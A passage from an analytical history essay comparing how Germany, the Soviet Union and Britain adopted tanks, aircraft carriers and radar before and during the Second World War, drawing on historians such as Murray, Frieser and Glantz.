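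In 1935 the German army formed its first three panzer, or armoured, divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. It used them in larger groups with each operation. Only one panzer division and some separate brigades moved into Austria in March 1938, where bad driving and poor organisation embarrassed the army. In Poland it grouped panzer and motorised divisions into corps, and in France it put several corps under a single commander, Kleist.

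German tank crews could also coordinate by radio. Weapons and Warfare notes that every medium tank had a receiver, unit commanders could also transmit, and 135 special vehicles carried commanders and their equipment. Frieser estimated that Germany had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as France.

The best example of learning is the army's review of its own performance after beating Poland. Within a week the army asked every unit for a report, and by mid-October it had issued its first findings. They said that tanks had often fought without proper infantry support and that some commanders had sent them in small groups. Infantry had attacked half-heartedly, and reconnaissance was poor. Murray observed that higher headquarters criticized more harshly. He found little sign that officers feared admitting mistakes would hurt their careers.

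The army then spent six months correcting them. It laid out twelve-day courses for company and platoon commanders, replaced most of the staff at the infantry school with men who had seen combat, and asked for reports on the courses.

The Germans had not absorbed all the lessons. At Sedan, Guderian at first kept his tanks apart from the other arms. He mixed them with infantry within three days, during the fighting around Stonne, south of the town. This quick correction supports Murray's argument, but the initial separation shows that integration was incomplete even in the corps that led the attack.

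### Doubters in the German army

Some German officers also resisted the tank. General Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the army group in the Ardennes, had watched a pre-war tank exercise and told Guderian that it was "all nonsense". Murray describes the four "light divisions", which mixed motorised troops and tanks, as a sop to the cavalry. They did badly in Poland, and over the winter the army converted them into panzer divisions with about 220 tanks each, roughly half of them Czech-built, according to Weapons and Warfare. Without these conversions, Germany would have had six panzer divisions instead of ten.

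The German army also hesitated for years. It formed no further panzer divisions between 1935 and late 1938, partly because of production problems and partly because officers disagreed about what tanks were for. After the Polish campaign, some infantry officers wanted tanks of their own. The high command refused because it had too few and wanted to concentrate them, though a French general with the same shortage might have given them to the infantry.

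General Ludwig Beck, the chief of staff until 1938, and Werner von Fritsch, the army's commander, created the first panzer divisions, and both helped write the manual that made the divisions easy for the army to absorb. Yet Guderian's memoirs, *Panzer Leader*, describe the adoption of the tank as one visionary's struggle against reactionaries, and portray Beck as a man with no grasp of modern technology. Murray calls the memoirs dishonest for presenting the panzer force as a revolution. The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* traces the belief in a deliberate blitzkrieg to Guderian's book and to Liddell Hart.

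Guderian still mattered. In a 1937 book he argued for concentrating tanks and moving them quickly, and in 1940 he did what he had recommended. Reviewers have criticised Frieser both for ignoring this book and for making Guderian look all-knowing in battle, and both criticisms may be fair. On balance, Guderian drove the tanks faster than his army wanted, but the army had already accepted most of his ideas.

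### Luck, skill and the punishment of France

Frieser and Murray disagree less than they seem to. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the German plan had to succeed at five steps: reaching the Meuse unbombed, crossing it, breaking out, evading a halt order and reaching the sea before the Allies cut the corridor. If an average army had an even chance at each step, and the steps were independent, it would succeed at all five about 3 per cent of the time:

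- 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

If better training raised the chance at each step to 80 per cent, the plan would succeed about a third of the time:

- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

On these numbers, integration makes victory ten times as likely, but the plan still fails more often than it works. If so, the Germans earned their success, as the critics argue, but were also lucky, as Frieser argues.

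Germany's choice of plan also mattered, apart from its tanks. Tooze thinks that if Germany had attacked under the plan of October 1939, with the tanks it had then, a draw would have been a good result. The failure of the frontal attack at Gembloux supports this view. When Germany resumed the offensive in June, the French had begun to adapt to German methods, but they had already lost too much.

France's defeat in 1940 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that slow adopters lose to their rivals. France was slow to integrate its tanks, and this hurt it at Sedan, where a better-prepared armoured division might have struck Guderian's flank. The New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, a review of Lloyd Clark's 2016 history, says concentrated French tanks could have stopped the Germans on several occasions. But France also sent its best troops to the wrong place, misread intelligence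 and replaced its commander in the middle of the battle. Slow adoption made defeat more likely, but it does not by itself explain why France collapsed in six weeks.

Tanks able to operate independently were usable by the mid-1930s in both Germany and France. The Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks, so until Hitler ignored it the army experimented with motor vehicles and studied tanks on paper and, in secret, in Russia. It fielded panzer divisions from 1935 and had integrated them well, though not fully, by May 1940. The other nine-tenths of its divisions still marched or rode in trucks without tanks of their own. Limited production, the treaty and disagreement over the tank's role delayed adoption. Money after 1933 and the experience of Poland did most to end the delay.

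The existential threat is harder to date. In the 1920s Germany lay between France and Poland with an army of 100,000 men, and its officers had good reason to feel exposed. By the late 1930s nobody was about to invade it, and it rearmed largely because Hitler wanted to expand. After September 1939 it faced a war with France and Britain that its generals thought they would probably lose if it lasted long. Hitler had brought this threat on Germany, and it pushed the generals to gamble on panzer divisions that many of them still distrusted.

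## Why did the Red Army disband its mechanised corps and then rebuild them?

The Soviet Union's Red Army created its first mechanised corps, with 490 tanks, about three years before Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935. The corps is usually dated to 1932, although the American army historian David Glantz (1990), in *Soviet Operational Art and Tactics in the 1930s*, dates it to 1931. The Red Army abolished its mechanised corps in January 1940, began forming new ones that summer, and lost most of them within weeks of the German invasion of June 1941.

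### Deep battle

In the 1920s Soviet officers studied how to get through a defended zone before the enemy closed the gap, the problem that had defeated the attackers of 1915. They had less reason than the French to treat the fighting of 1918 as the model for future wars, because they had fought a civil war in which small forces moved quickly over huge distances.

Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had commanded the failed advance on Warsaw in 1920, concluded that no single blow could destroy an army spread along a modern front, so victory would take a series of operations. In a 1929 book, the staff officer Vladimir Triandafillov estimated that the series would have to last a month and reach 150 to 200 kilometres into enemy territory. He wanted tanks, supported by aircraft, to make the breach. Soviet officers called the planning of such a series *operational art*, a level between tactics, which concerns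 single battles, and strategy, which concerns the whole war. Richard Harrison's *The Russian Way of War* (2001) traces the history of the idea from the war against Japan in 1904.

The Red Army of the 1920s consisted mostly of infantry and horse cavalry, and it expected to advance five or six kilometres a day. Stalin's first Five-Year Plan, a programme of forced industrialisation, gave it factories that could build tanks. The army formed a mechanised brigade in May 1930, issued instructions on deep battle in 1933 and 1935, and made the doctrine official in its Field Regulations of 1936. Strictly, "deep battle" meant breaking through the defended zone and "deep operation" meant the larger campaign beyond it, though many later writers use "deep battle" for both.

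An attack was to go through these stages:

1. Aircraft and artillery struck the whole depth of the defence at once.
2. Infantry attacked with tanks in three groups. One group kept close to the infantry, another fired on enemy guns and tanks, and a long-range group drove through the defended zone, sometimes ahead of the infantry.
3. Mechanised and cavalry corps passed through the breach and pushed 70 to 100 kilometres into the enemy's rear, where airborne troops landed to help them.
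4. Forces advancing from different directions met behind the enemy and surrounded him.

French attacks stopped after four or five kilometres so that the guns could move up. The Soviet plan avoided this halt by using aircraft and tanks against targets beyond the guns' reach, and by sending in troops who had not fought for the breach.

According to Glantz, the method called for infantry to advance 10 to 15 kilometres a day and mobile forces 40 to 50. At those rates, tanks would reach an objective 200 kilometres away in four or five days and infantry in 13 to 20, so the tanks would be on their own for more than a week with only the fuel and spare parts they brought. Planners also wanted 50 to 100 tanks for each kilometre of the breakthrough sector, so an army attacking on 20 to 30 kilometres would have needed 1,000 to 3,000.

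By 1936 the Red Army had four mechanised corps, six separate mechanised brigades, and more than eighty tank battalions or companies in its infantry divisions. Unlike France, it had not had to choose between using tanks to support infantry and using them independently. But its tanks lacked the radios they needed to coordinate, and Glantz thinks the deep operation still existed only in theory.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Storm of Steel* summarises Mary Habeck's book comparing Soviet and German doctrine. It describes the two doctrines as identical in many respects and claims that both countries fully implemented them, which is hard to reconcile with Glantz's judgement. The review essay *German and Soviet Military Doctrinal Innovation before World War II* concludes that neither army borrowed extensively from the other. This contradicts a later Soviet claim, quoted by Glantz, that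 Germany had taken its methods from Soviet theorists.

### The arrests of 1937 and 1938

Interrogators tortured Tukhachevsky into confessing that he was a German agent, and Stalin had him shot in June 1937. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) follows 1,864 officers who received ranks equivalent to general in the mid-1930s.

| Fate by the end of 1939 | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
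| Executed | At least 780 | 42% |
| Died awaiting trial, or by suicide during arrest | 30 | 2% |
| Sentenced to prison camps | Up to 161 | 9% |
| Arrested and later released | At least 117 | 6% |
| Died of unrelated causes before the purge | About 20 | 1% |
| Unknown | 127 | 7% |
| Not arrested (the remainder) | About 630 | 34% |

The arrests in the table add up to about 58 per cent. The paper's abstract gives almost two thirds, which would be right only if the police had also arrested nearly everyone whose fate is unknown.

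Historians disagree about what Stalin feared. Whitewood (2015), in *Subversion in the Red Army and the Military Purge of 1937-38*, argues that the purge makes sense only in light of Soviet leaders' long-held view that the army was vulnerable to subversion. Zakharov and Sonin think Stalin was acting in advance against a possible coup. They reasoned that a purge aimed at real plotters would spread through the plotters' connections. But an officer's arrest was only weakly related to the arrest of his superior or subordinates, and many of Tukhachevsky's former subordinates survived, so Stalin was probably not responding to one particular conspiracy. Whitewood's explanation could still be right, since a ruler who distrusts his whole army may not look for a particular group of plotters.

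Zakharov and Sonin also found that, among officers of the same rank, the police were more likely to arrest the younger ones. They conclude that Stalin targeted the most competent, because an army that promotes on merit promotes able officers sooner. In 1941–42 the army promoted younger officers faster, which they take as support. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because the younger officers at a given rank may also have been more ambitious or better connected politically, and a wartime army may prefer younger men for their stamina.

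The purge's effect on command is clearer. In *Failure and Success in the First Months of the Great Patriotic War*, Holtrop (2000) reviews Glantz's later book *Stumbling Colossus* and reports 39,090 promotions in the year from March 1937, in an officer corps that had numbered nearly 107,000. Of the 138 students in the 1937 class of the General Staff Academy, 68 went straight to important posts and 60 were purged and shot. By June 1941 officers typically commanded units two levels above those their experience had prepared them for. The army was growing quickly and would have been short of experienced commanders anyway, but the purge made the shortage much worse, especially at the top.

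### Why the army abolished the corps

The army kept its mechanised corps for two and a half years after Tukhachevsky's death, renaming them tank corps in 1938, so it did not disband them simply because Stalin had condemned their creators. In November 1939 a commission under Grigory Kulik, a deputy defence commissar, recommended replacing the four corps with fifteen smaller motorised divisions. On 15 January 1940 the army abolished the corps and put their tanks into brigades that would work closely with the infantry.

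Soviet tank specialists who had served in the Spanish Civil War reported that large tank units were hard to control and vulnerable to artillery. Spain was a poor test, because only a few hundred Soviet tanks fought there, and never as a corps. In August 1939 General Georgy Zhukov beat the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border, using several small armoured brigades. His superiors paid more attention to how long the battle had taken than to what the tanks had achieved.

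The occupation of eastern Poland in September 1939 gave the critics better evidence. The 15th and 25th Tank Corps met little resistance, yet they suffered badly from breakdowns and supply shortages, and their commanders struggled to control them. A corps that could not cross Poland in good order was unlikely to advance 200 kilometres behind a German front.

The commission gave its advice before Soviet troops invaded Finland on 30 November, so their failures there cannot explain it, although Holtrop's review ties the decision to that war. Those failures may have made the advice easier to approve in January. According to Bozek, in *The Soviet-Finnish War, 1939-1940*, Stalin later blamed the army's performance on the generation of officers who had developed its doctrine, many of whom were dead by then.

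The purge probably mattered most in shaping how the army reacted to its difficulties. The Germans had met similar trouble in Austria and Poland, but they responded with training courses and larger tank formations. The Red Army had just seen German tank formations help destroy Poland. Its own corps had real faults, and even Tukhachevsky would have struggled to direct hundreds of tanks without enough radios. But the officers most likely to argue for fixing the corps were gone, and the survivors had good reason not to defend the ideas of a man executed as a traitor.

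Glantz makes much the same argument, but his evidence for it relies heavily on Soviet military histories from the 1960s and 1970s, when writers could blame Stalin and had an interest in showing that the army's own theorists had been right.

### Thirty thousand tanks on paper

The German victory over France stunned the Soviet leadership and left the Red Army as the only large army on the continent opposing Germany. In the summer of 1940 the Red Army began forming nine mechanised corps, and in February and March 1941 it started on another twenty. Each was to have about 36,000 men and 1,031 tanks, roughly twice as many tanks as the corps of the early 1930s. Glantz notes that the term "deep operations" did not return with the new corps.

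The plan was far beyond what the army owned:

- 29 corps × 1,031 tanks = 29,899 tanks

The Red Army had 22,530 tanks on 1 January 1941, according to Tank Archives (2021), a website that translates Soviet documents. It needed 2,100 KV heavy tanks and 4,200 T-34 medium tanks, the two new models that could withstand German guns, but had 243 KVs and 350 T-34s. By June it had 504 KVs and 892 T-34s, but it was also trying to equip many more units.

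### The state of the corps in June 1941

Tank Archives' *Common Questions* (2015) gives archival figures from the historian Dmitry Shein for the districts facing Germany. The figures include tankettes, tractors and training vehicles.

| Condition | Vehicles in the western districts |
|---|---|
| New | 2,157 |
| Used, and either fit for service or needing light repairs | 8,986 |
| Needing repairs in a regional workshop | 1,476 |
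| Needing a factory or central workshop | 1,362 |
| Total | 13,981 |

The used vehicles in the second row were officially fit for service, but an inspection that spring found that a quarter of the tanks in this category could not fight because the army had no spare track links for them. Shein estimated that 7,000 to 7,500 Soviet tanks were ready for battle, against about 4,000 German tanks and self-propelled guns.

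Other evidence suggests that the tanks were in better condition than this. *Tank Technical Support* (Art, 2018), a thread on a history forum, quotes a report on six mechanised corps of the Southwestern Front, the army group in Ukraine. Of their 3,710 tanks, 87 were away for repair and 157 stayed behind with breakdowns when the war began, so 93 per cent were able to set out. These figures can be consistent with Shein's, because a tank that could leave its barracks might still lack the parts to keep going. The report of one division, translated by Tank Archives (2016), describes marches of 900 to 1,000 kilometres between 26 June and 7 July without spare parts or spare engines. The division's KVs had arrived about a week before the war, and their drivers had not learned to handle them.

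Shortages of other equipment did as much harm as the condition of the tanks:

- The army had 12 per cent of the 76-millimetre armour-piercing shells it needed. The 2nd Tank Division, near the Baltic, had none.
- It had 38 per cent of the mobile workshops it needed and was short of nearly 50,000 fuel trucks.
- Only 221 of the 892 T-34s, about a quarter, had radios.

Many of the missing trucks and tractors were supposed to come from farms and factories once war began. On the Northwestern Front, the mechanised corps received 200 of the 10,000 vehicles they needed. By 11 July, less than three weeks after the invasion, these corps had practically ceased to exist.

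In western Ukraine, around Brody, Soviet mechanised corps counter-attacked between 23 and 30 June with about 3,500 tanks. They lost to about 750 German tanks under Kleist, who had led the advance through the Ardennes a year earlier. The Soviet 10th Tank Division lost 99 per cent of its working tanks in three weeks, about half of them because it could not repair or recover them. According to *Technical Report from the 10th Tank Division, August 1941*, published by Mark's Russian Military History, the division had five master mechanics, and its repair battalion spent the first days of the war defending a town. The division had only other tanks to tow damaged ones, and a KV often broke down while towing.

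### The smaller corps of 1942

After these losses the army made the brigade its largest tank unit, because it lacked the tanks and officers for anything bigger. It brought back tank corps in the spring of 1942, with fewer than 200 tanks each, and grouped some of them into tank armies. The first tank armies mixed tanks with marching infantry, and the Germans beat them badly that summer. In the autumn the army added new mechanised corps. *Mechanized Corps*, a study of their transport, counts thirteen during the war, with about 200,000 men, 4,000 armoured vehicles and 22,000 motor vehicles in total. Each had an average of about 15,000 men and 300 armoured vehicles, less than half the size planned in 1941, and more than five motor vehicles for every armoured one.

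Between 19 and 23 November 1942, Soviet forces broke through on both sides of Stalingrad, and tank and mechanised corps met behind the German Sixth Army, close to what the 1936 regulations had described. *The Evolution of Soviet Tank and Mechanized Forces in the Second World War* traces the new organisation to high command studies that combined pre-war doctrine with lessons from failures that had caused heavy losses. Soviet officers had therefore kept or recovered the theory while the army was losing the formations designed to use it.

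### Orders and trained men

Usable tanks that could operate independently existed by the early 1930s, and the Red Army was the first to field them in large formations, but it did not integrate them until late 1942. Throughout the 1930s, Soviet leaders expected capitalist states to attack, but the existential threat became immediate only after France fell. The August 1939 pact with Hitler probably made it easier to abolish the corps in January 1940.

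The threat led the army to issue orders faster than it could train crews and commanders. The 7,000 or so tanks that Shein thought ready for battle would have filled about seven full-strength corps, while the Southwestern Front alone had eight. With fewer corps, each could have had more experienced officers, mechanics and trucks. But the Germans also destroyed the 4th and 6th Mechanised Corps in the summer of 1941, although both were fully formed and had many of the new tanks. If the army had kept its original four corps, some of their staffs would have had eight or nine years of practice by then. Instead, it broke them up in January 1940 and began rebuilding within six months.

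The purge is harder to explain with the strong form of the claim about rivalry, which assumes that governments fear foreign armies more than anything else. In 1937 Stalin feared his own army more, and he weakened it while Germany and Japan were arming. Rivals can push a state to adopt new methods only if its ruler trusts his officers enough to let them learn those methods.

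## Why did Britain fall behind in aircraft carriers but lead in radar?

In the 1930s Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers while building the best air defence system in the world. The same government and Treasury paid for both, so comparing them is close to an experiment on why adoption succeeds or fails. The comparison is imperfect because the two technologies were developed against different threats and belonged to different services.

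In 1918 the Royal Navy was far ahead of every other navy in flying aircraft from ships. That year it completed Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. In September 1939 Britain had seven carriers, while the United States had five first-line carriers, according to Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011) in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*. But *The Fleet Air Arm of the Royal Navy* lists only 232 aircraft in front-line naval units, and 56 of those were reconnaissance types that mostly flew from other warships. The remaining 176 averaged about 25 per carrier, compared with 72 on American carriers on the eve of war.

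### An air arm with two masters

In April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service, which had about 2,500 aircraft, with the army's to form the Royal Air Force (RAF). The admirals were preoccupied with submarines and hardly objected, according to The Naval Review's *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (1994). They spent the next two decades trying to undo the merger.

From 1923 the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force shared control of what became the Fleet Air Arm. The Air Ministry administered it and provided 30 per cent of its pilots (*The Fleet Air Arm*, The Spectator, 1937). The ministry was also responsible for designing and producing the aircraft, which the Admiralty commanded only while they were on board ship.

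This arrangement gave able officers little reason to make a career in naval flying. RAF pilots won promotion by believing in strategic bombing, and naval officers who flew spent time away from the ships that led to high command. No naval officer commanded even a flight, a unit of about six aircraft, until 1927. In the United States, Congress required carrier captains to be qualified fliers, and Admiral William Moffett ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. Van Tol (1998), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, adds that the RAF consistently opposed larger air groups on carriers because every aircraft for the navy meant one fewer for the RAF.

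The Admiralty cared about aviation. Hush-Kit's *Fleet Air Arm Myths No 4* (2020), an article on an aviation website, points to its long campaign to regain control of naval aviation from the RAF and to the corps of naval observers it created to give some of its officers an understanding of flying. But some of the worst decisions were the navy's own. The navy, not the RAF, wanted its fighters to carry a second man to navigate over the sea, and the extra weight made them slower than land-based fighters. *Naval Aviation Development in World War II* (Lockhart, 2018) blames such requirements on senior officers who had never flown. RAF control probably explains why so few senior naval officers were fliers.

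Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence policy, settled the quarrel. Hansard's *Fleet Air Arm* records that Neville Chamberlain announced in July 1937 that ship-borne aircraft would pass to the Admiralty, while flying boats and other shore-based aircraft would stay with the RAF. He admitted many details remained to be settled. The Admiralty took full control only on 24 May 1939, a little over three months before the war, and the RAF immediately asked for its aircrew back, according to FAAOA's *On this day 24 May 1939* (2013).

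### Filling the flight deck

After each landing, British crews took the aircraft down to the hangar by lift before the next one could land. This kept the landing area safe and protected the aircraft from weather, but it limited each carrier to the number of aircraft that fitted in its hangar.

The American carrier Langley copied this method at first and could keep only six aircraft in the air. In 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons. He had come from the Naval War College, where officers played war games with model fleets. The games suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once, and that whichever side struck first would probably win. Reeves told Langley's crew to find ways to launch and land aircraft faster.

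Their solution was the *deck park*. They stretched a barrier of cables across the deck and parked aircraft in front of it. After each landing they lowered the barrier, rolled the aircraft forward and raised it again for the next. Suppose that clearing the deck by lift took two minutes per aircraft and the barrier cut this to 30 seconds:

- 36 aircraft × 2 minutes = 72 minutes
- 36 aircraft × 0.5 minutes = 18 minutes

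These times are illustrative, but they show why the British method limited the size of a strike. The last pilots to land would have had to keep an hour's extra fuel. *Midway* (Wildenberg, 2005) reports that Langley could keep 16 aircraft in the air by February 1926 and 22 a year later, and that it sailed with 42 on board in April 1928. In January 1929 the much larger Saratoga launched 83 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal.

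Japan began by copying Britain. An unofficial British mission went there in 1921 to train naval fliers, and Japan's first two large carriers, Akagi and Kaga, had several flight decks stacked at the bow, much like British ships of the time. The arrangement worked badly, and the navy rebuilt both ships in the mid-1930s. Wildenberg concedes that no document proves the idea came from Britain. He thinks the Americans were lucky that Britain had stopped sharing information with them by 1922. Waltz expected states to copy the most capable power, but in this case that would have meant adopting a flawed design.

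Japanese crews also kept their aircraft in the hangar, but they had bigger ships than Britain, and their navy controlled its own aviation. In April 1941 Japan grouped its carriers into the First Air Fleet, which attacked Pearl Harbor that December. No other navy had yet organised so many carriers to strike together. But Japan relied on a small number of highly trained pilots. Tsukamoto's *Naval Air Operation* cites an estimate of about 3,500 Japanese naval pilots at the start of the war, compared with more than 6,000 in the American navy and marines. The First Air Fleet had to borrow instructors from training units to man its newest carriers.

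The British figures below come from an Admiralty memorandum of 4 September 1939, as reproduced in the forum thread *How big was the FAA in Sept 1939?* The other figures are Wildenberg's averages.

| Carrier | Date | Fighters | Other aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American average | 1941 | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Japanese average | 1941 | 21 | 42 | 63 |
| Ark Royal | 1939 | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Glorious | 1939 | 12 | 36 | 48 |
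| Courageous | 1939 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Ark Royal, which entered service in 1938, carried almost as many aircraft as a Japanese carrier. Britain's low average per carrier was therefore due in large part to its older ships and a shortage of aircraft. The aircraft were also poor. The standard torpedo bomber, the Swordfish, was a biplane that flew at less than 150 miles an hour.

### The case for the British carriers

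Tsukamoto, drawing on the historian Geoffrey Till, argues that Britain's circumstances explain most of its lag in carriers. The United States and Japan expected to fight each other across the Pacific, and the Americans had few island bases, so only carriers could take American aircraft to the battle. Britain had to plan for war with Germany, Italy and Japan, and feared the bombing of London. Its carriers would often fight within reach of land-based bombers.

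This explains the next class of British carriers. Armoured Carriers, a website about these ships, describes Ark Royal as a design for the open Pacific and Illustrious, which followed it, as one for the Mediterranean and the North Sea. Illustrious had an armoured box around its hangar. The armour's weight limited the ship to about 36 aircraft, a sacrifice the American navy thought unacceptable. Admiral Reginald Henderson, who had corrected the shipping figures in 1917, pressed for the armour.

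Armouring carriers made sense in 1936, when ships had no radar. A carrier would have had only a few minutes' warning of an attack, too little for its fighters to climb and intercept. In January 1941 Illustrious survived several heavy bombs from German dive-bombers, and in 1945 British carriers were operating again within hours of suicide attacks like those that disabled American ships. By then, though, radar had made it possible to stop many attackers before they arrived, and American admirals thought the British ships carried too few aircraft to attack in strength.

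The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is a weaker explanation for Britain's lag in carriers. Tsukamoto argues that the treaty's limit on each navy's total carrier tonnage left Britain with outdated ships while its rivals converted large battlecruisers. But the treaty classed existing carriers as experimental and let their owners replace them at any time. Britain kept its old carriers mainly because it could not afford new ones, as van Tol recognises.

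Britain also shared its faith in the battleship with the other two navies. The Royal Navy expected its carriers to find the enemy fleet, slow it with torpedoes and spot for the guns, but all three navies thought battleships would decide a war. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) finds that American officers still treated carriers as support in 1941, until the loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor forced them to rely on carriers.

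British fliers made good use of their slow aircraft. In November 1940 biplanes from Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto by night and put half its battleships out of action for the loss of two aircraft. But slow aircraft could do this only in the dark or where there were no enemy fighters. In April 1942 Japanese carrier aircraft sank the carrier Hermes and two heavy cruisers in the Indian Ocean, and the British fleet could do little to stop them. By 1945 most of the carrier aircraft in Britain's Pacific fleet were American types.

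### From Daventry to Biggin Hill

In 1934 A.P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, went through the ministry's files on air defence and warned that Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years unless science found a new way to stop bombers. The army then listened for engines with large concrete sound mirrors, which gave only a few minutes' warning of fast aircraft. The ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College London, which first met in January 1935.

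Officials had also asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that this would take far too much power, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to be detected. A metal rod reflects radio waves most strongly when it is half a wavelength long. A bomber's wings spanned about 25 metres, so the best wavelength was about 50 metres.

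Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of research for the RAF, insisted on a demonstration before he would release money. The test used the BBC's existing transmitter at Daventry, in the English Midlands, which broadcast at a wavelength of 49 metres. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth near the transmitter while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe watched a screen in a van several miles away. The signal reflected from the aircraft interfered with the signal direct from the transmitter, so the display rose and fell as the bomber passed. The three men followed the bomber for about eight miles.

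The test proved detection but did not measure distance. For that the scientists sent short pulses and timed the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

An echo that returned after a thousandth of a second came from 150 kilometres away. By the end of 1935 the team could track aircraft far out to sea, and the government approved the first stations of what became Chain Home, a line of radar masts along the coast.

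Tizard also wanted to know how ground controllers would use radar to guide fighters to bombers. From the summer of 1936 the RAF ran trials at Biggin Hill, south-east of London. The radar chain did not yet exist, so the staff gave controllers the positions of friendly bombers as if radar had supplied them. The controllers then radioed courses to the fighters.

Working out each course with instruments took too long, so Tizard suggested a simple rule. Draw a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber, and measure the angle between that line and the bomber's course. The fighter then flies at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so both aircraft have the same distance to fly to the meeting point. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 30 degrees:

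- distance for each = 40 ÷ (2 × cos 30°) ≈ 23 miles
- a bomber at 180 miles an hour takes about 7.7 minutes
- a fighter at 300 miles an hour takes about 4.6 minutes

The fighter reaches the interception point first and can wait there. If the bomber turns, the controller again measures the angle, which pilots called the "Tizzy angle". The RAF was working out how to use radar reports before it had a working chain of radar stations to send them.

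### How a report reached a pilot

By September 1939 about twenty Chain Home stations watched the approaches to Britain, and Dowding, who had led Fighter Command since 1936, had connected them to his squadrons. In the summer of 1940 a report travelled through these steps within a few minutes:

1. A station's operator, often a member of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, estimated a raid's distance, direction, height and size, and telephoned the *filter room* at Dowding's headquarters.
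2. Staff there compared the reports of neighbouring stations. A direction that was wrong by three degrees would put a raid 80 miles away about four miles out of place, but the distances were accurate. So they drew an arc at the measured distance from each station, and the raid lay where the arcs crossed. They also removed friendly aircraft.
3. The filter room passed a single track to the operations rooms, where plotters moved counters across a map table.
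4. Chain Home looked out to sea, so after the raiders crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear and reported by telephone.
5. A group commander chose which squadrons to send. A controller at a sector airfield then directed them by radio until the pilots saw the enemy.

Controllers also tracked their own fighters, which sent out a radio tone at regular intervals so that ground stations could take bearings on them. Dowding could keep his squadrons on the ground until they were needed, instead of wearing them out on patrols.

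Much of this organisation was older than radar. London had operations rooms and observers linked by telephone in 1918, and the Observer Corps dated from 1925. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* fairly calls Dowding a "system-builder", but he was improving an existing system.

Chain Home missed low-flying aircraft until the RAF added a second type of station, and its estimates of height and numbers were often wrong. At night a controller could bring a fighter within a few miles of a bomber, but the pilot could not see it. German bombers flew over London with little interference in the autumn of 1940, and night defence became effective only in 1941, when fighters carried good radar of their own.

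### Better sets in Germany

Germany also had radar before the war, and its sets were more refined. Freya, its main early-warning set, worked on a wavelength of about 2.4 metres, so it needed a much smaller aerial than Chain Home and could be turned and moved. Watson-Watt chose cruder equipment that industry could deliver soon, arguing that better equipment would come too late or never.

German radar was also useful in battle. In December 1939 it detected a formation of British bombers near Wilhelmshaven, and fighters destroyed about half of them. But in 1940 the German air force had no filter room combining reports from the whole coast and no national network for directing fighters. Its leaders planned to attack neighbouring countries and expected anti-aircraft guns to provide most of the defence at home. The Strategy Bridge describes an air force built to support the army's advance, and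 such a force had little use for a fixed chain of radar stations. The navy and the air force also developed radar separately and told each other little about their work.

Germany changed quickly once it was under attack. As British night bombing grew, General Josef Kammhuber built a belt of radar stations from 1940 onward, each guiding a fighter within its own area. Germany already had the engineers and the radar sets, so this is good evidence that the earlier delay came from how its leaders expected to fight.

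### Two results from one government

| | British carriers | British radar and fighter control |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | 1918 for scouting; mid-1930s for strikes on battleships | 1937 |
| Threat | Japan, far away; Germany and Italy, neither with a working carrier | German bombers within reach of London |
| Fielded | From 1918, with too few aircraft | 1937–39 |
| Integrated | About 1944, with American aircraft and methods | Summer 1940 by day, 1941 by night |
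| Cause of delay | Divided control, shortage of money, old ships, the navy's own requirements | Time to develop and build it |
| What ended the delay | War and American supplies | Fear of bombing kept it short |

The difference in threat explains much of this contrast. Ministers thought bombers could destroy the country, but no enemy in Europe had a carrier. Inskip's decisions followed these priorities. He bought more fighters than the RAF had asked for, while his settlement for the Fleet Air Arm came too late to do much before the war. The RAF's leaders had long favoured bombers over both fighters and naval aircraft, but fighters got the money once ministers were frightened. Barry Posen gives ministers more of the credit for Britain's air defence, while Stephen Rosen gives more to airmen.

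Radar and carriers also differed in how they were organised. Fighter Command owned its aircraft and operations rooms, while two ministries hostile to each other shared the Fleet Air Arm. Because both the threat and the organisation varied, the British case alone cannot show which mattered more. Japan could not conquer the United States, yet the American navy got far more out of its carriers than Britain did. It had money, controlled its own aircraft and tested its ideas at sea. Van Tol distinguishes an enemy from a technical rival and thinks competition with the Royal Navy did much to drive early American carrier development, although the two countries were never likely to fight. An existential threat can speed adoption, as British radar shows, but the American navy adopted carriers well without one.

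### American radar off Guadalcanal

The United States Navy had a difficulty similar to Germany's. When it landed marines on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, in August 1942, many of its ships had radar, but few officers knew how to use it in battle. On the night of 8–9 August, a Japanese force slipped past two American destroyers whose radar was supposed to give warning. Nearby land interfered with the sets, and the crews overestimated the radar's range. The Allies then lost four heavy cruisers off Savo Island.

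On 13 November the cruiser Helena, which had a new surface-search radar, detected a Japanese force about 15 miles away. Admiral Daniel Callaghan commanded from another cruiser, San Francisco, which lacked the new radar, so he had to ask for reports on the same voice radio channel he used to give orders. The two fleets were very close to each other before his ships opened fire. Callaghan was killed and his force lost six ships. Two nights later Admiral Willis Lee, who had studied radar closely, used it from the battleship Washington to wreck a Japanese battleship before the Japanese could locate him.

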